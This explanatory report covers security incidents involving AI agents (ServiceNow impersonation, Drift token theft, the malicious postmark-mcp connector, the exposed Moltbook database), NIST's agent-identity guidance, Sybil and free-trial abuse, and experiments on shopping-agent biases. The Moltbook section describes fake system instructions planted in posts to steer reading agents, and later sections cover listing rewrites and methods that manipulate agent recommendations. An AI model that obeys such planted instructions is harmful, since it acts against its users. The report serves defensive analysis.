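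Authentication failed here, and agents made the failure much worse. Someone who impersonates an employee to a simple chatbot can do only what its scripted conversations allow, but an agent that can create records lets the same impersonator change the system. eSecurity Planet's *ServiceNow AI Flaw Allows Unauthenticated User Impersonation* also rates the risk highest where agents run with elevated privileges. ServiceNow's entry in the public vulnerability records, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges".

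Strong login checks would have prevented the impersonation. Each customer needs its own secret, and an employee should have to sign in through the company's normal login before the chatbot links a conversation to their account. Limiting what the agents could do would have reduced the damage if the login failed. An agent that resets passwords and orders laptops doesn't need to create administrators, and a company could require a second person to approve each new administrator.

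### Salesloft Drift: valid tokens, wrong holder

Salesloft, a sales software company, owned Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. TechRadar's *Salesloft breached to steal OAuth tokens for Salesforce data-theft attacks* explains that Drift connected to Salesforce to sync conversations, sales leads and support cases between the two systems. To allow this, each customer had granted Drift access tokens for its Salesforce data, and Salesloft held every customer's tokens.

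From 8 to 18 August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce customers, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, later found that the intruder had been in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

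The thieves copied records of users, customer accounts, support cases and sales opportunities. CyberInsider reports that they then searched the copies for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. People often paste passwords and keys into support cases when they need help. Cloudflare, one of the companies affected, searched the data stolen from it and found 104 of its API tokens. According to Wiz, a cloud security company, the thieves also got into a small number of Google email accounts through a separate Drift connection.

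Salesloft revoked all connections between Drift and Salesforce on 20 August, according to the security company Field Effect. Salesloft asked customers to reconnect, but its notice didn't mention that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google disclosed the theft on 26 August. A customer who read only Salesloft's notice could have reconnected Drift without changing the passwords that the thieves had found in the customer's support cases. Salesforce disabled its integrations with Salesloft and removed Drift from its app store.

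Salesforce's checks worked as designed, since the tokens were genuine and the customers had agreed to the access. But these were bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so Salesforce wasn't checking whether the program using a token was really Drift. Drift's language model played no part in the theft, and the same tokens stolen from a conventional program would have been just as useful to the thieves. Salesforce's undated *Security Advisory* describes how the company cut off another connected app, Klue Battlecards, after unusual activity that may have exposed some customers' data.

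Agents add to this risk because they give companies a reason to issue more tokens with wider access. A developer who can't predict which records an agent will need is tempted to let it read everything.

### How much one token exposes

Take an invented company with 20,000 customers in Salesforce. For each customer it keeps 1 account record, 12 support cases and 3 sales opportunities, which makes 16 records per customer and 320,000 in total. A thief with a token can copy at most

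min(*S*, *r* × *t*)

records, where *S* is the number of records the token can reach, *r* is the number the thief can copy per hour, and *t* is the number of hours the token keeps working after the theft. Assume that *r* is 50,000.

| What the token can reach | Works until revoked | Works for one hour |
|---|---|---|
| All customers | 320,000 records | 50,000 records |
| One customer | 16 records | 16 records |

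The broad, long-lived token exposes 20,000 times as many records as the one-hour token limited to a single customer, and almost all of this difference comes from scope. A thief could copy everything with the broad token in 6.4 hours, and the Drift thefts went on for ten days. Even the broad one-hour token exposes 50,000 records, and the thief can take the most valuable ones first.

A token's lifetime matters more when a thief finds the token long after it was issued. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US government's standards agency, points out that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief who finds a one-hour token in last month's log can't use it, but a token that works until someone revokes it may still give full access.

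However, an agent with narrow tokens needs a lot of them. Suppose the company's chat agent has 300 conversations a day, each with a different customer and its own one-hour token. An average of 12.5 tokens would be valid at any moment, so a thief who copied them all at once could reach around 200 records. A thief who stayed in the agent's systems for ten days could collect 3,000 tokens and copy 48,000 records, or 15% of the total. That is still a serious theft, but the company would have ten days to notice it instead of an afternoon.

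These figures apply only if the thief can't renew a token. In the Drift case, the thieves also stole refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. An access token that expires after an hour gives little protection if the thief can use a refresh token to get a new one. The refresh token has to be just as limited, or tied to the program that received it.

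NIST recommends tying tokens to their holders with a method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession. As with Web Bot Auth, the program signs each request with a private key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. This would stop someone who found a token in a log, but it might not stop an intruder who had broken into the agent's systems, because the key could be there too. The company could keep the key from being stolen this way by storing it in hardware that signs requests without releasing it.

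Limiting a token to one customer is also hard, because a typical scope covers a kind of data, such as support cases, rather than one customer's cases. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that NIST mentions, lets a program request narrower access, but the service has to support it. Some jobs also need access to every customer's records. An agent that lists next month's renewals has to check them all, although its token could be limited to names and renewal dates.

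Record counts can also understate the damage. If one of the 16 records contains a password for the customer's cloud account, the thief can reach much more than 16 records. Companies should also remove passwords and keys from support cases, which reduces the harm from a leak whatever kind of token the thief has.

### The Postmark connector: permission used as granted

The unofficial Postmark server mentioned earlier, postmark-mcp, let an agent send email through a company's Postmark account. In September 2025 its author released a version with a line of code that sent a blind copy of every message to an address the author controlled. The security company Koi Security discovered the code. People were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week, but that figure doesn't show how many were using it or how much mail it copied. The author then withdrew the package from npm, the public library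 where developers got it. That stopped new downloads, but installed copies kept running, so users had to remove the package themselves and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

The missing check was a review of the connector's new version. Postmark's login worked, and the connector's job required permission to send mail. A one-hour token wouldn't have stopped the copying, because the connector would have received a new one whenever it had more mail to send. AgentBound, which confines a server to approved files and web addresses, probably wouldn't have stopped it either. The copies went out through Postmark's own service, which any policy for this connector would have to allow.

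Malicious updates to software packages are much older than agents, but with an agent, nobody looks at the outgoing message. Most people who write an email see the list of recipients, while someone who asks an agent to send an invoice may see only "Sent". Reviewing each update before installing it, as a company can do with tool descriptions, would have worked well here because one added line is easy to find when comparing two versions. Installing connectors only from the company that runs the service also helps, but people installed this one even though Postmark had nothing to do with it.

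### Logs that name the agent and its principal

Logs can help companies cut a theft short and see afterwards what was taken, though they can't prevent it. According to TheNote's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, the thieves in the Drift case deleted the export jobs they had run in Salesforce, but the logs survived. Companies could therefore reconstruct the queries.

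Such a theft is harder to recognise while it is happening, because if the log records only the token, every request appears to come from Drift. Log entries are more useful if they also record who the agent is working for and the reason for the request. For the invented company, a normal entry might read "Chat agent, for a visitor from customer 4417, read 12 support cases." A request by the same agent for all 320,000 records, with no visitor attached, would stand out, and the service could block it automatically instead of waiting for someone to read the log.

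Many set-ups make this impossible. NIST warns against running agents under their users' own accounts, because the log then can't show whether the employee or the agent deleted a file. The ServiceNow flaw would have caused a similar problem, since the log would have listed the attacker's actions under the impersonated employee's name. In the Postmark case, the useful evidence was in the email service's record of recipients, where the same unfamiliar address appeared on every message.

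Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, goes further and proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity tied to evidence such as a signature of its current code and model. Services would check this evidence before every critical operation, and an altered agent would fail the check. The same check on connectors would have flagged the new version of postmark-mcp as different from the old one. But it wouldn't have shown that the change was malicious, and a user who approved every update would still have approved that one.

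### What NIST recommends, and how far it has got

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began this work in February 2026 with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper consists mostly of questions. One is how a company can give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what the agent will do. Another is how the company can tell whether a user may see the result when an agent combines data from several sources. NIST proposed a project to answer such questions by building working examples from existing standards, including OAuth and MCP.

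More than 600 responses came in, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST drew on them for its August post, which contains its clearest advice so far:

- Give each agent its own identity and credentials, linked to the person or system operating it, and don't let it borrow a person's password.
- Use short-lived tokens that work for only one service and allow only what the task needs.
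- Run agents on a user's own computer in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the files and commands they can reach.
- Ask people for approval sparingly, because they start clicking "allow" without reading.

NIST compares the last problem to an attack in which a thief sends login prompts to someone's phone until they accept one. It also notes that an agent could misuse MCP's feature for asking users questions by requesting a password, which the MCP specification warns against.

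On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse, prepared with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that they are written for federal agencies and cloud providers and cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. The guidelines aren't specific to agents, but they are the NIST work most directly relevant to the Drift thefts. A second post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October.

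The programme for a talk on 10 November described the project as still in planning. NIST plans to finish it with a practice guide, including examples built in its laboratory from commercial products. The guide won't be legally binding, and companies that connect agents now can't wait for it. But most of what NIST recommends already exists. Its main complaint in August was that companies were repeating old mistakes because the insecure way to connect an agent is usually the quickest.

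Several commenters on the August post, some with products to sell, thought better agent identity wouldn't be enough. The GitHub leak supports their view, since the agent had valid permission for every step. The case for narrow tokens still holds, because they limit what an agent can do whatever the reason for its behaviour. Better identity also wouldn't have fixed Asana's bug, because the server failed to separate customers who had identified themselves correctly.

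A larger gap is that the project will begin with agents that companies run on their own systems. Booth and colleagues leave outside agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. NIST acknowledges that consumers' agents are harder to manage, because a business has little control over the identity of a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer if the two share a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, is in the early stages of developing credentials that would link an agent to its user. NIST expects customers to keep sharing passwords with their agents until the secure method is also easy.

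## Moltbook: a service that could not tell who its agent users were

Moltbook, a discussion forum that opened on 28 January 2026, was built for the kind of outside agents that NIST's project has left for later. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, modelled it on Reddit but reserved posting, commenting and voting for AI agents, while people could only read. Within days the site claimed 1.5 million agents, some of which seemed to be founding a religion or plotting against humanity.

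### Joining through the API

An agent registered by calling Moltbook's API. The site gave it an API key and a code that its owner could use in a post on X to claim the agent. The agent then sent the key with everything it posted. Most members ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent at set intervals so that it can act without a prompt.

A key shows only that the sender has it, so a person with a key could write a post and send it with a short command. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site couldn't tell an agent from a person with a script and didn't limit how fast someone could register accounts.

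In February Moltbook added a reverse CAPTCHA, a maths puzzle in garbled text that a model can solve in the time allowed but a person usually can't. A person can still get a model to solve the puzzle and then post anything they like, so a correct answer shows only that the sender has access to a model.

Meta bought Moltbook in March for an undisclosed sum. In June the site listed 2.9 million registered agents and described about 207,000 of them (7%) as "human-verified".

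### The open database

On 31 January Wiz found a key to Moltbook's Supabase database in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. Supabase expects such keys to be public and relies on row-level rules to limit what they can access, but Moltbook, whose code Schlicht had said was written entirely by AI, had no such rules. Anyone could therefore read the API keys of all 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private conversations, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts. Anyone could also rewrite any post and so plant instructions for thousands of agents to read. Moltbook fixed the last vulnerability about three hours after Wiz first contacted the company.

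The database listed only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each. A typical owner probably ran far fewer, since a few people with a registration script could account for most of the total, and the June figures suggest that many agents never had a verified owner. The owner figure is also an unreliable count of people, because one person can open several X accounts. Activity gives a better idea of the site's size. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyses more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

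### How much did people direct?

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to tell which agents were acting on their own. An OpenClaw agent should post at fairly even intervals unless a person keeps prompting it, which makes the intervals uneven. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.2, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but give about 1.4. Li classed the 15.3% of agents that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced, with the rest unclear. None of the six themes that made Moltbook famous, including the religion and the anti-human manifestos, started with a clearly autonomous agent.

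The percentages are uncertain because Li had no agents known to be autonomous or human-influenced to test the method on, and left out the 82% of accounts with fewer than five posts. Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Li reports that human-influenced agents came back first, but elsewhere in the paper attributes a jump in the autonomous share to scheduled agents coming back first.

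The two groups also overlap. The Moltbook users interviewed in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) mostly influenced their agents through the material, direction and constraints they gave them, and didn't dictate individual posts. An agent that posts every four hours without a prompt may still be promoting a cryptocurrency because its owner told it to.

*When Agents Talk* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the site's first 17 days and counted 18.28% as harmful. Most of these were labelled "manipulative", a category on which human reviewers often disagreed with the model. Only 1.48% of all posts were plainly malicious, such as scams and attempts to steal API keys.

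### One operator, many accounts

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities to get more influence or benefits than it is entitled to. Four Moltbook accounts, which Li thinks had a single controller, wrote 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February. On 31 January, two other accounts, also probably run by one person, published 7,179 posts, including 4,999 in one minute. Some of these posts contained fake system instructions for other agents to upvote and follow.

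Upvotes were a poor guide to quality. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments received none, so a few fake accounts could lift a post above most others.

ERC-8004, a public standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains, stops an agent's registered owner from rating it, but the owner can still rate it from another address. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) looked for groups of reviewers whose addresses had received their first money from the same source. Without those groups' ratings, many agents had no valid ratings left.

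Limits on each account weaken in the same way. If an account may read 50 pages a minute, someone with 88 accounts can read 4,400.

Free trials are a more lucrative target. Stripe's chief executive, Patrick Collison, said in May that one in six new sign-ups at AI companies came from people stealing tokens (Roberts, 2026, *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking havoc*). A trial of ordinary software costs its maker almost nothing, but an AI trial includes computing that a thief can use or resell. The thieves' agents use it up within minutes, before anyone can investigate. Lin and Wang say in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that a tool Stripe sells blocked more than 550,000 suspicious trials at four AI companies in two months, preventing an estimated $4.4 million in losses, or $8 per trial.

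### What a $5 credit yields

Suppose an AI service gives every new account $5 of free credit, and an abuser with $600 to spend can use or resell the credit at full value.

| Cost of an account | Accounts for $600 | Profit per account | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 60,000 | $4.99 | $299,400 |
| $6 | 100 | −$1.00 | −$100 |
| $6 for a phone number that verifies five accounts | 500 | $3.80 | $1,900 |

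At one cent, the scheme pays back 500 times its cost. At $6, it loses money only if the abuser has to pay that every time. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) show in *Identity Amortization* how sharing undermines this kind of defence. Using 2013–14 prices for phone-verified Google accounts, they calculate that a company would overestimate an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3 if it assumed one phone number per account.

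They also compare ways to fix this. At the higher of the two SIM card prices they consider, limiting each number to three accounts removes the attacker's saving and adds no cost for a customer who wants one account. Raising the other costs of opening an account would make an honest account 2.3 times as expensive and still leave the attacker some of the saving. However, the limit inconveniences people who have a good reason to keep several accounts on one number.

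Actual prices are much closer to one cent than to $6. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that vendors charge an average of 8 cents to get a fake Shopify account through the text-message check, and 12 cents for Amazon. The average across platforms was 26 cents with an American number and $4.93 with a Japanese one, which would still leave a 7-cent profit on a $5 credit. Having to resell the credit at a discount hurts the abuser more. If stolen credit sold for 20 cents on the dollar, the abuser would lose 20 cents on each account that shared a number, though one-cent accounts would still make 99 cents each.

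An account price high enough to deter people from abusing a free credit may not deter other kinds of abuse. A seller who expects $20 of profit from a fake review will pay $6 for the account.

### Crawlers, customers' agents and hostile bots

*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites an estimate that automated traffic made up more than 53% of web traffic in 2025. In Cloudflare's figures from December 2025, people made 47% of requests for web pages and bots other than AI crawlers made 44%, which leaves about 9% for AI crawlers. Some of these crawlers fetch hundreds of thousands of pages for every visitor they send back.

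These totals don't separate agents working for a customer from hostile bots, but narrower counts give some idea of each. Bain's estimate that agents make 0.4% of online purchases suggests that customers' agents are still rare among online buyers. Collison's figure of one in six suggests that abuse is common where a new account comes with something worth stealing. The two figures measure different things, so they can't show which kind of traffic is larger overall.

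A service often can't tell from a visitor's behaviour what kind of visitor it is. An agent comparing kettles for a customer may use the same model and browser software as a competitor's bot copying prices, and open the same 50 pages. A fraudulent sign-up can involve exactly the same clicks as an honest one, because the abuse is that the same person has opened 200 other accounts.

Clues from one setting can also mislead in another. Very regular timing suggests a bot on a site for people, but Li took it as the mark of a genuine agent on Moltbook. Checking for repeated text wouldn't have caught the four prolific commenters, whose comments were more varied than average. The timing across their accounts revealed them, because when more than one of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. They then switched to commenting in near-simultaneous batches, so a filter looking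 for 12-second gaps would soon have stopped working. Puzzles are no more dependable. Porcelli cites a program that passes every challenge in a common type of CAPTCHA in no more attempts than a person needs.

Stripe looks for cards, devices and payment histories that link accounts across all the businesses it serves. This is more promising than judging a single visit, but only a company that can follow people's payments across many businesses can do it. It also makes mistakes. Stripe claims 90% accuracy, and if a tenth of the 550,000 blocked trials came from honest users, four companies turned away 55,000 potential customers.

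### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it establishes | Cost in privacy | Cost in openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | How much one account or address is doing | Low | Slows heavy users and people who share an address |
| Deposit or payment | That somebody put money at risk | The payment company usually learns who paid | Shuts out people who can't pay |
| Account tied to a verified principal | Who is responsible, and which agents share an owner | High, because somebody has to hold identity records | Shuts out anonymous users |
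| Agent identifier | That requests come from the same agent or operator | Low if many people use the same operator | Favours operators that sites already know |
| Proof of a distinct person | That a real person vouches for the account, within a fixed quota | Low in the best designs | Shuts out people without an accepted credential |

A **rate limit** is the easiest control to add, and it protects servers from both honest and hostile traffic, which was SAP's stated concern. It would have stopped one account from posting thousands of times in a minute. But 1.5 million accounts posting once an hour would still produce 25,000 posts a minute, so a service also has to limit registrations.

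A deposit directly raises the price of an account. But if the service returns the money after a month, an abuser can reuse the same $6 for another account. The deposit works only if the service detects the abuse before refunding the money. An AI company can avoid the problem by dropping the free credit and charging for use as it happens, but this will put off some of the newcomers that free trials attract.

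*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends **tying each agent to a verified principal**, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same one. Moltbook had a weak version of this. Its database linked agents to owners, so it could have counted one vote per owner. A $5 credit for every agent would have cost $7.5 million, compared with $85,000 for one credit per owner. But verifying a fake X account costs about 10 cents, so the check on the owner has to be much stronger than a post on X. A stronger check usually means collecting identity documents, which a leak like Moltbook's would then expose along with email addresses.

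An **agent identifier**, such as the key used to sign a web request, lets a service recognise an agent it has dealt with before. It doesn't stop one person from creating a thousand agents, each with its own key. For example, the fake reviewers on ERC-8004 all had valid addresses.

**Proof of a distinct person** addresses this. World, a private project, scans people's irises and says it has verified about 18 million people. Porcelli proposes using the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer their residents. A person would show their official ID to one approved issuer, which would supply a limited number of anonymous tokens. A website would accept a token without learning who the person is or whether they had visited before. People could let their agents use the tokens, so the site would admit only agents that a person vouches for.

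The design isn't ready for general use. It needs the wallets and an approved issuer, and the cap on each person's tokens can't be enforced until wallets stop people from enrolling repeatedly under different pseudonyms. People could also sell their tokens, much as users of an earlier system, Idena, rented out their keys. The privacy protections also prevent the website from linking two visits by the same person, so someone it has banned can keep returning until their tokens run out.

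## The ACES experiments: what shopping agents choose

A shop that knows an agent is acting for a genuine customer still has to get the agent to choose its products. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built ACES, a mock online shop where they could change anything on the page to find out what agents respond to.

The shop shows eight products in two rows of four, taken from real Amazon listings in categories such as toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. The agent gets a screenshot and a request to pick something that would suit a typical person. It explains its reasoning and adds one product to the basket. It can't open product pages, so it has to decide from the titles, pictures, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all without extended reasoning.

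### Picking the cheapest identical item

The simplest tests had one right answer. In some, all eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. An agent choosing at random would fail 87.5% of the time.

| Model | Failures, one item 1% cheaper | Failures, one item 10% cheaper | Failures, one item rated 0.1 stars higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
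| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some agents overlooked the difference. Others noticed it but treated the lower price as a display error or stated a preference for the standard price. When all eight prices differed by small random amounts, typically about 30 cents, GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest item 12.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 missed it 8.3%. These mistakes cost the customer very little, but they matter more to a seller who cuts prices by 1% and expects to win every agent's order.

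The three newest models almost always followed explicit instructions about budget, colour or brand.

### From coefficients to probabilities

Most shopping decisions have no single right answer, so Allouah and colleagues also measured how much each feature of a listing affected the agents' choices. They made 500 versions of the page for each category, shuffling the positions and altering the prices, ratings and review counts in each. They also gave random products in each version the labels "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (an endorsement from the shop) or "Only 3 remaining", so any consistent change in sales must come from the label and not from the quality of the product.

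They then fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of how people choose among options. It gives each product *j* a score:

*V*ⱼ = position + labels + *β*₁ ln(price) + *β*₂ (rating) + *β*₃ ln(reviews) + *θ*ⱼ

The position and label terms are also coefficients estimated from the data, and *θ*ⱼ covers everything that stays the same about the product, such as its brand. The probability that the agent picks product *j* is its share of the exponentiated scores:

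*P*ⱼ = exp(*V*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*V*ₖ)

For example, the "Overall Pick" coefficient for Claude Sonnet 4 is 1.060. If the agent picks a product 10% of the time without the label, the odds are 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111. The label multiplies these odds by exp(1.060) = 2.89, which gives 0.321. That is a probability of 0.321 / 1.321 = 24.3%, so the label more than doubles how often the agent picks the product.

The same calculation gives the following results for other changes to a product that starts at 10%:

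| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Price 10% lower | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| "Only a few left" label | 9% (may be chance) | 9% (may be chance) | 7% |

With all three models, an extra tenth of a star raises a product's chance of being chosen more than a 10% discount does. Allouah and colleagues estimate that, with Claude Sonnet 4, a seller who received the endorsement could charge 92% more without losing sales. That figure is an extrapolation, because only about 1% of the altered prices were at least double the original.

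No position on the page was best for every agent. If position had no effect, eight identical products would each get 12.5% of the sales. The estimated coefficients imply that GPT-4.1 would pick the top-left product 37% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 would most often pick the second product in the top row, at 27%, and Gemini the third, at 20%. Strong position effects also appeared when the agents received the products as a plain text list, much as they would through an API, so these preferences didn't come from reading a picture of the page.

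Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, but adding that the customer was also price-sensitive had a much larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4's price coefficient went from −1.74 to −5.64, and the endorsement no longer affected its choices or GPT-4.1's. A customer can therefore remove some of an agent's biases by telling it what she wants.

### When a sponsored place backfires

A sponsored listing moves a product to a better position but adds a label that makes agents less likely to choose it. Suppose a product in the bottom row gets 10% of an agent's orders, and its seller buys a sponsored place directly above, in the top row. The position and label coefficients together imply that its share would rise to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1, but only to 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

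In the text list, the label did much more harm with GPT-4.1. Moving from last to first place with a "Sponsored" label would cut the product's share from 10% to 5%, so the seller would pay for the placement and get fewer orders. With Claude Sonnet 4, the same move would raise the share to 30%. An advertiser can't know which result to expect unless the shop can tell it which agents are visiting. This is a problem for retailers such as Amazon that depend on advertising income.

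Advertising could move into the conversation with the assistant instead. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 people, in which many more people chose sponsored e-books when an AI system actively promoted them than when they appeared in ordinary search placement. Agents' tendency to penalize products labeled as sponsored protects customers only while the agent's maker isn't selling the advertising.

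### Rewriting a listing for an agent

Sellers can also change the text. For each category, Allouah and colleagues randomly picked one product that had made at least one sale. They gave GPT-4.1 the product's features and its competitors' sales figures, and asked for a title that would appeal more to an AI buyer without inventing anything. They then ran the same 200 shopping trips with the old title and the new one.

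On average, the new titles gained 2.7 percentage points of market share with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. But only six of the 24 combinations of category and model showed a statistically significant change, with gains of between 9 and 24 points.

A mousepad from the brand Aothia gained 21.8 points of market share with GPT-4.1 after its title was rewritten. The same title gained about 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2 with Gemini, though the Gemini gain could have been chance. Real sellers would probably gain less, since they seldom know every competitor's sales, and competitors can rewrite their titles too. Market shares add up to 100%, so the sellers can't all gain.

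Other methods have produced larger effects. According to the University of Illinois' *How to Test Whether Your Product Descriptions Influence AI Shopping Recommendations*, a method called CORE made the promoted product the top recommendation an average of 80.3% of the time across 15 categories.

### Better information or manipulation?

A rewritten listing gives better information if it helps the agent judge whether the product suits the customer, and is manipulation if it changes the agent's choice without helping it judge. By this test, much of Aothia's new title gives better information. The old title began by calling the product leather and only later specified PU leather, which is synthetic. The new one specifies PU leather from the start and moves "non-slip" and "waterproof" nearer the front.

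The word "Large", which the rewrite added, is a borderline case. The pad measures 23.6 by 13.7 inches, which is large for a mouse pad but not for a desk mat, and the title uses both terms. The old title already gave the dimensions, so "Large" added no information for an agent that could use them, but it might help an agent that doesn't know how big a mouse pad usually is. It would be misleading to call the word false, and a seller could reasonably defend it, but it may have won sales from pads that were just as big and weren't described as large.

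In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how strongly such wording affects models' choices. They showed models two products matched on price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. At equal prices, the models chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time for each of six kinds of wording, so all six looked equally strong. But the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, depending on the wording.

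One of the strongest phrases was "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", set against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" on the other product. Both state the same fact, so a customer whose agent pays more for the first product because of the wording gets nothing for the extra money. But "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" is useful evidence if it's true.

Agents may not reward sellers for honesty, though. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how agents choose between software tools based on written descriptions, as in MCP. Adding heavy praise to a description raised a tool's share by 43 and 44 points with two small models. In a separate exploratory test, adding invented statistics and endorsements to vague praise changed the share by −2 points. This gives honest sellers little reason to make specific, checkable claims, since such claims did no better than vague praise alone.

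### Which biases persist in newer models

Allouah and colleagues updated their study in December 2025. They report that agents had got better at tasks with one clearly right answer, but still penalised sponsored labels, rewarded endorsements and had strong position biases that differed between models. A poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, from the same team, lists Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview among the models tested.

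Studies from 2026 suggest that position matters less. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma compared five models with data on human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. Agents looked at more listings than people did, and their chance of looking at a listing fell less as its rank dropped. Position affected the final choice mainly when models used less reasoning effort. The original ACES tests switched extended reasoning off, so they may overstate position bias in agents that reason for longer.

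*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that the fifth hotel on a list lost only 3.7 points compared with the first, averaged across models. Most models barely responded to position, but the older Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also found little position bias in most models, and more in people.

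Susceptibility to wording seems more persistent, although many of the models Buecheler and colleagues tested were old, including GPT-4o. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* also found that prices, ratings and persuasive cues substantially shifted agents' choices. The study used ABxLab, a system on which MIT Media Lab ran more than 80,000 shopping experiments with 17 models.

### What a mock shop leaves out

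An ACES agent sees one page, spends no money and knows nothing about the customer, whereas real agents can open product pages, read reviews, compare several shops and remember what a customer bought before. The vague request probably exaggerates the biases, because an agent with few instructions has to rely on labels and ratings. ACES also had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether agents choose worse than people.

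The logit model also simplifies by assuming that a product that gains sales takes them from all the others in proportion to their shares. In practice, an endorsed black mousepad would probably take more sales from other black mousepads than from pink ones. This makes predictions about particular competitors unreliable, but it doesn't undermine the finding that endorsements help, which rests on random assignment.

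Many agents also don't make the final decision. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) studies a setting where the AI makes a shortlist and the customer picks from it, so a seller mainly needs to get onto the shortlist. Muse, which asks for approval before it buys, falls somewhere between this and an agent that makes the final decision itself.

### How coding agents choose services

A coding agent often has more freedom than a shopping agent. When a developer asks it to add a database, it can choose one, install it and write the code that depends on it. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests in real software projects, without naming any products.

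In some categories, Claude Code chose the same service almost every time. Amplifying, which published the study, reports in its *Tech Directory* that Claude Code chose Stripe in 64 of 70 responses about payments and GitHub Actions in 152 of 162 responses about testing and releasing code automatically.

But Claude Code's most common choice overall was to build something from scratch, which it did in 12 of the 20 categories. When asked for feature flags, which switch a feature on for selected users, it wrote its own system instead of recommending LaunchDarkly, which sells one. For many software companies, the main competitor may therefore be code that the agent can write in a few minutes. Payments are harder to replace this way, because a business can't quickly write its own connection to the card networks.

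Coding agents may not choose a service just because it has a good agent interface. In *how ai coding agents choose your stack*, Ong attributes their choices to a mix of training data, the project's existing software, vendors' influence and users' settings. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) cites evidence that the libraries Claude Code recommends change when a new model arrives, but not when only the surrounding tool changes. Better documentation, which the start-up Armature offers to produce, helps if the agent looks it up, but does much less for a new service if the agent picks a familiar name from memory.

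The agent's maker may also have a product to promote. Amplifying (2026) found that when OpenAI's Dots builds apps, it defaults to OpenAI's own platform, which runs on Cloudflare, rather than separate outside services. It also found that coding agents made different choices when asked the same questions in English and Chinese.

These tests probably overstate how often an agent has a free choice. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined agents' contributions to real projects and found that the libraries they added were mostly for testing and development. This suggests that an agent is most likely to choose a service when a project begins, before the team has settled on a database or a payment company.

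### Concentrated demand and sudden shifts

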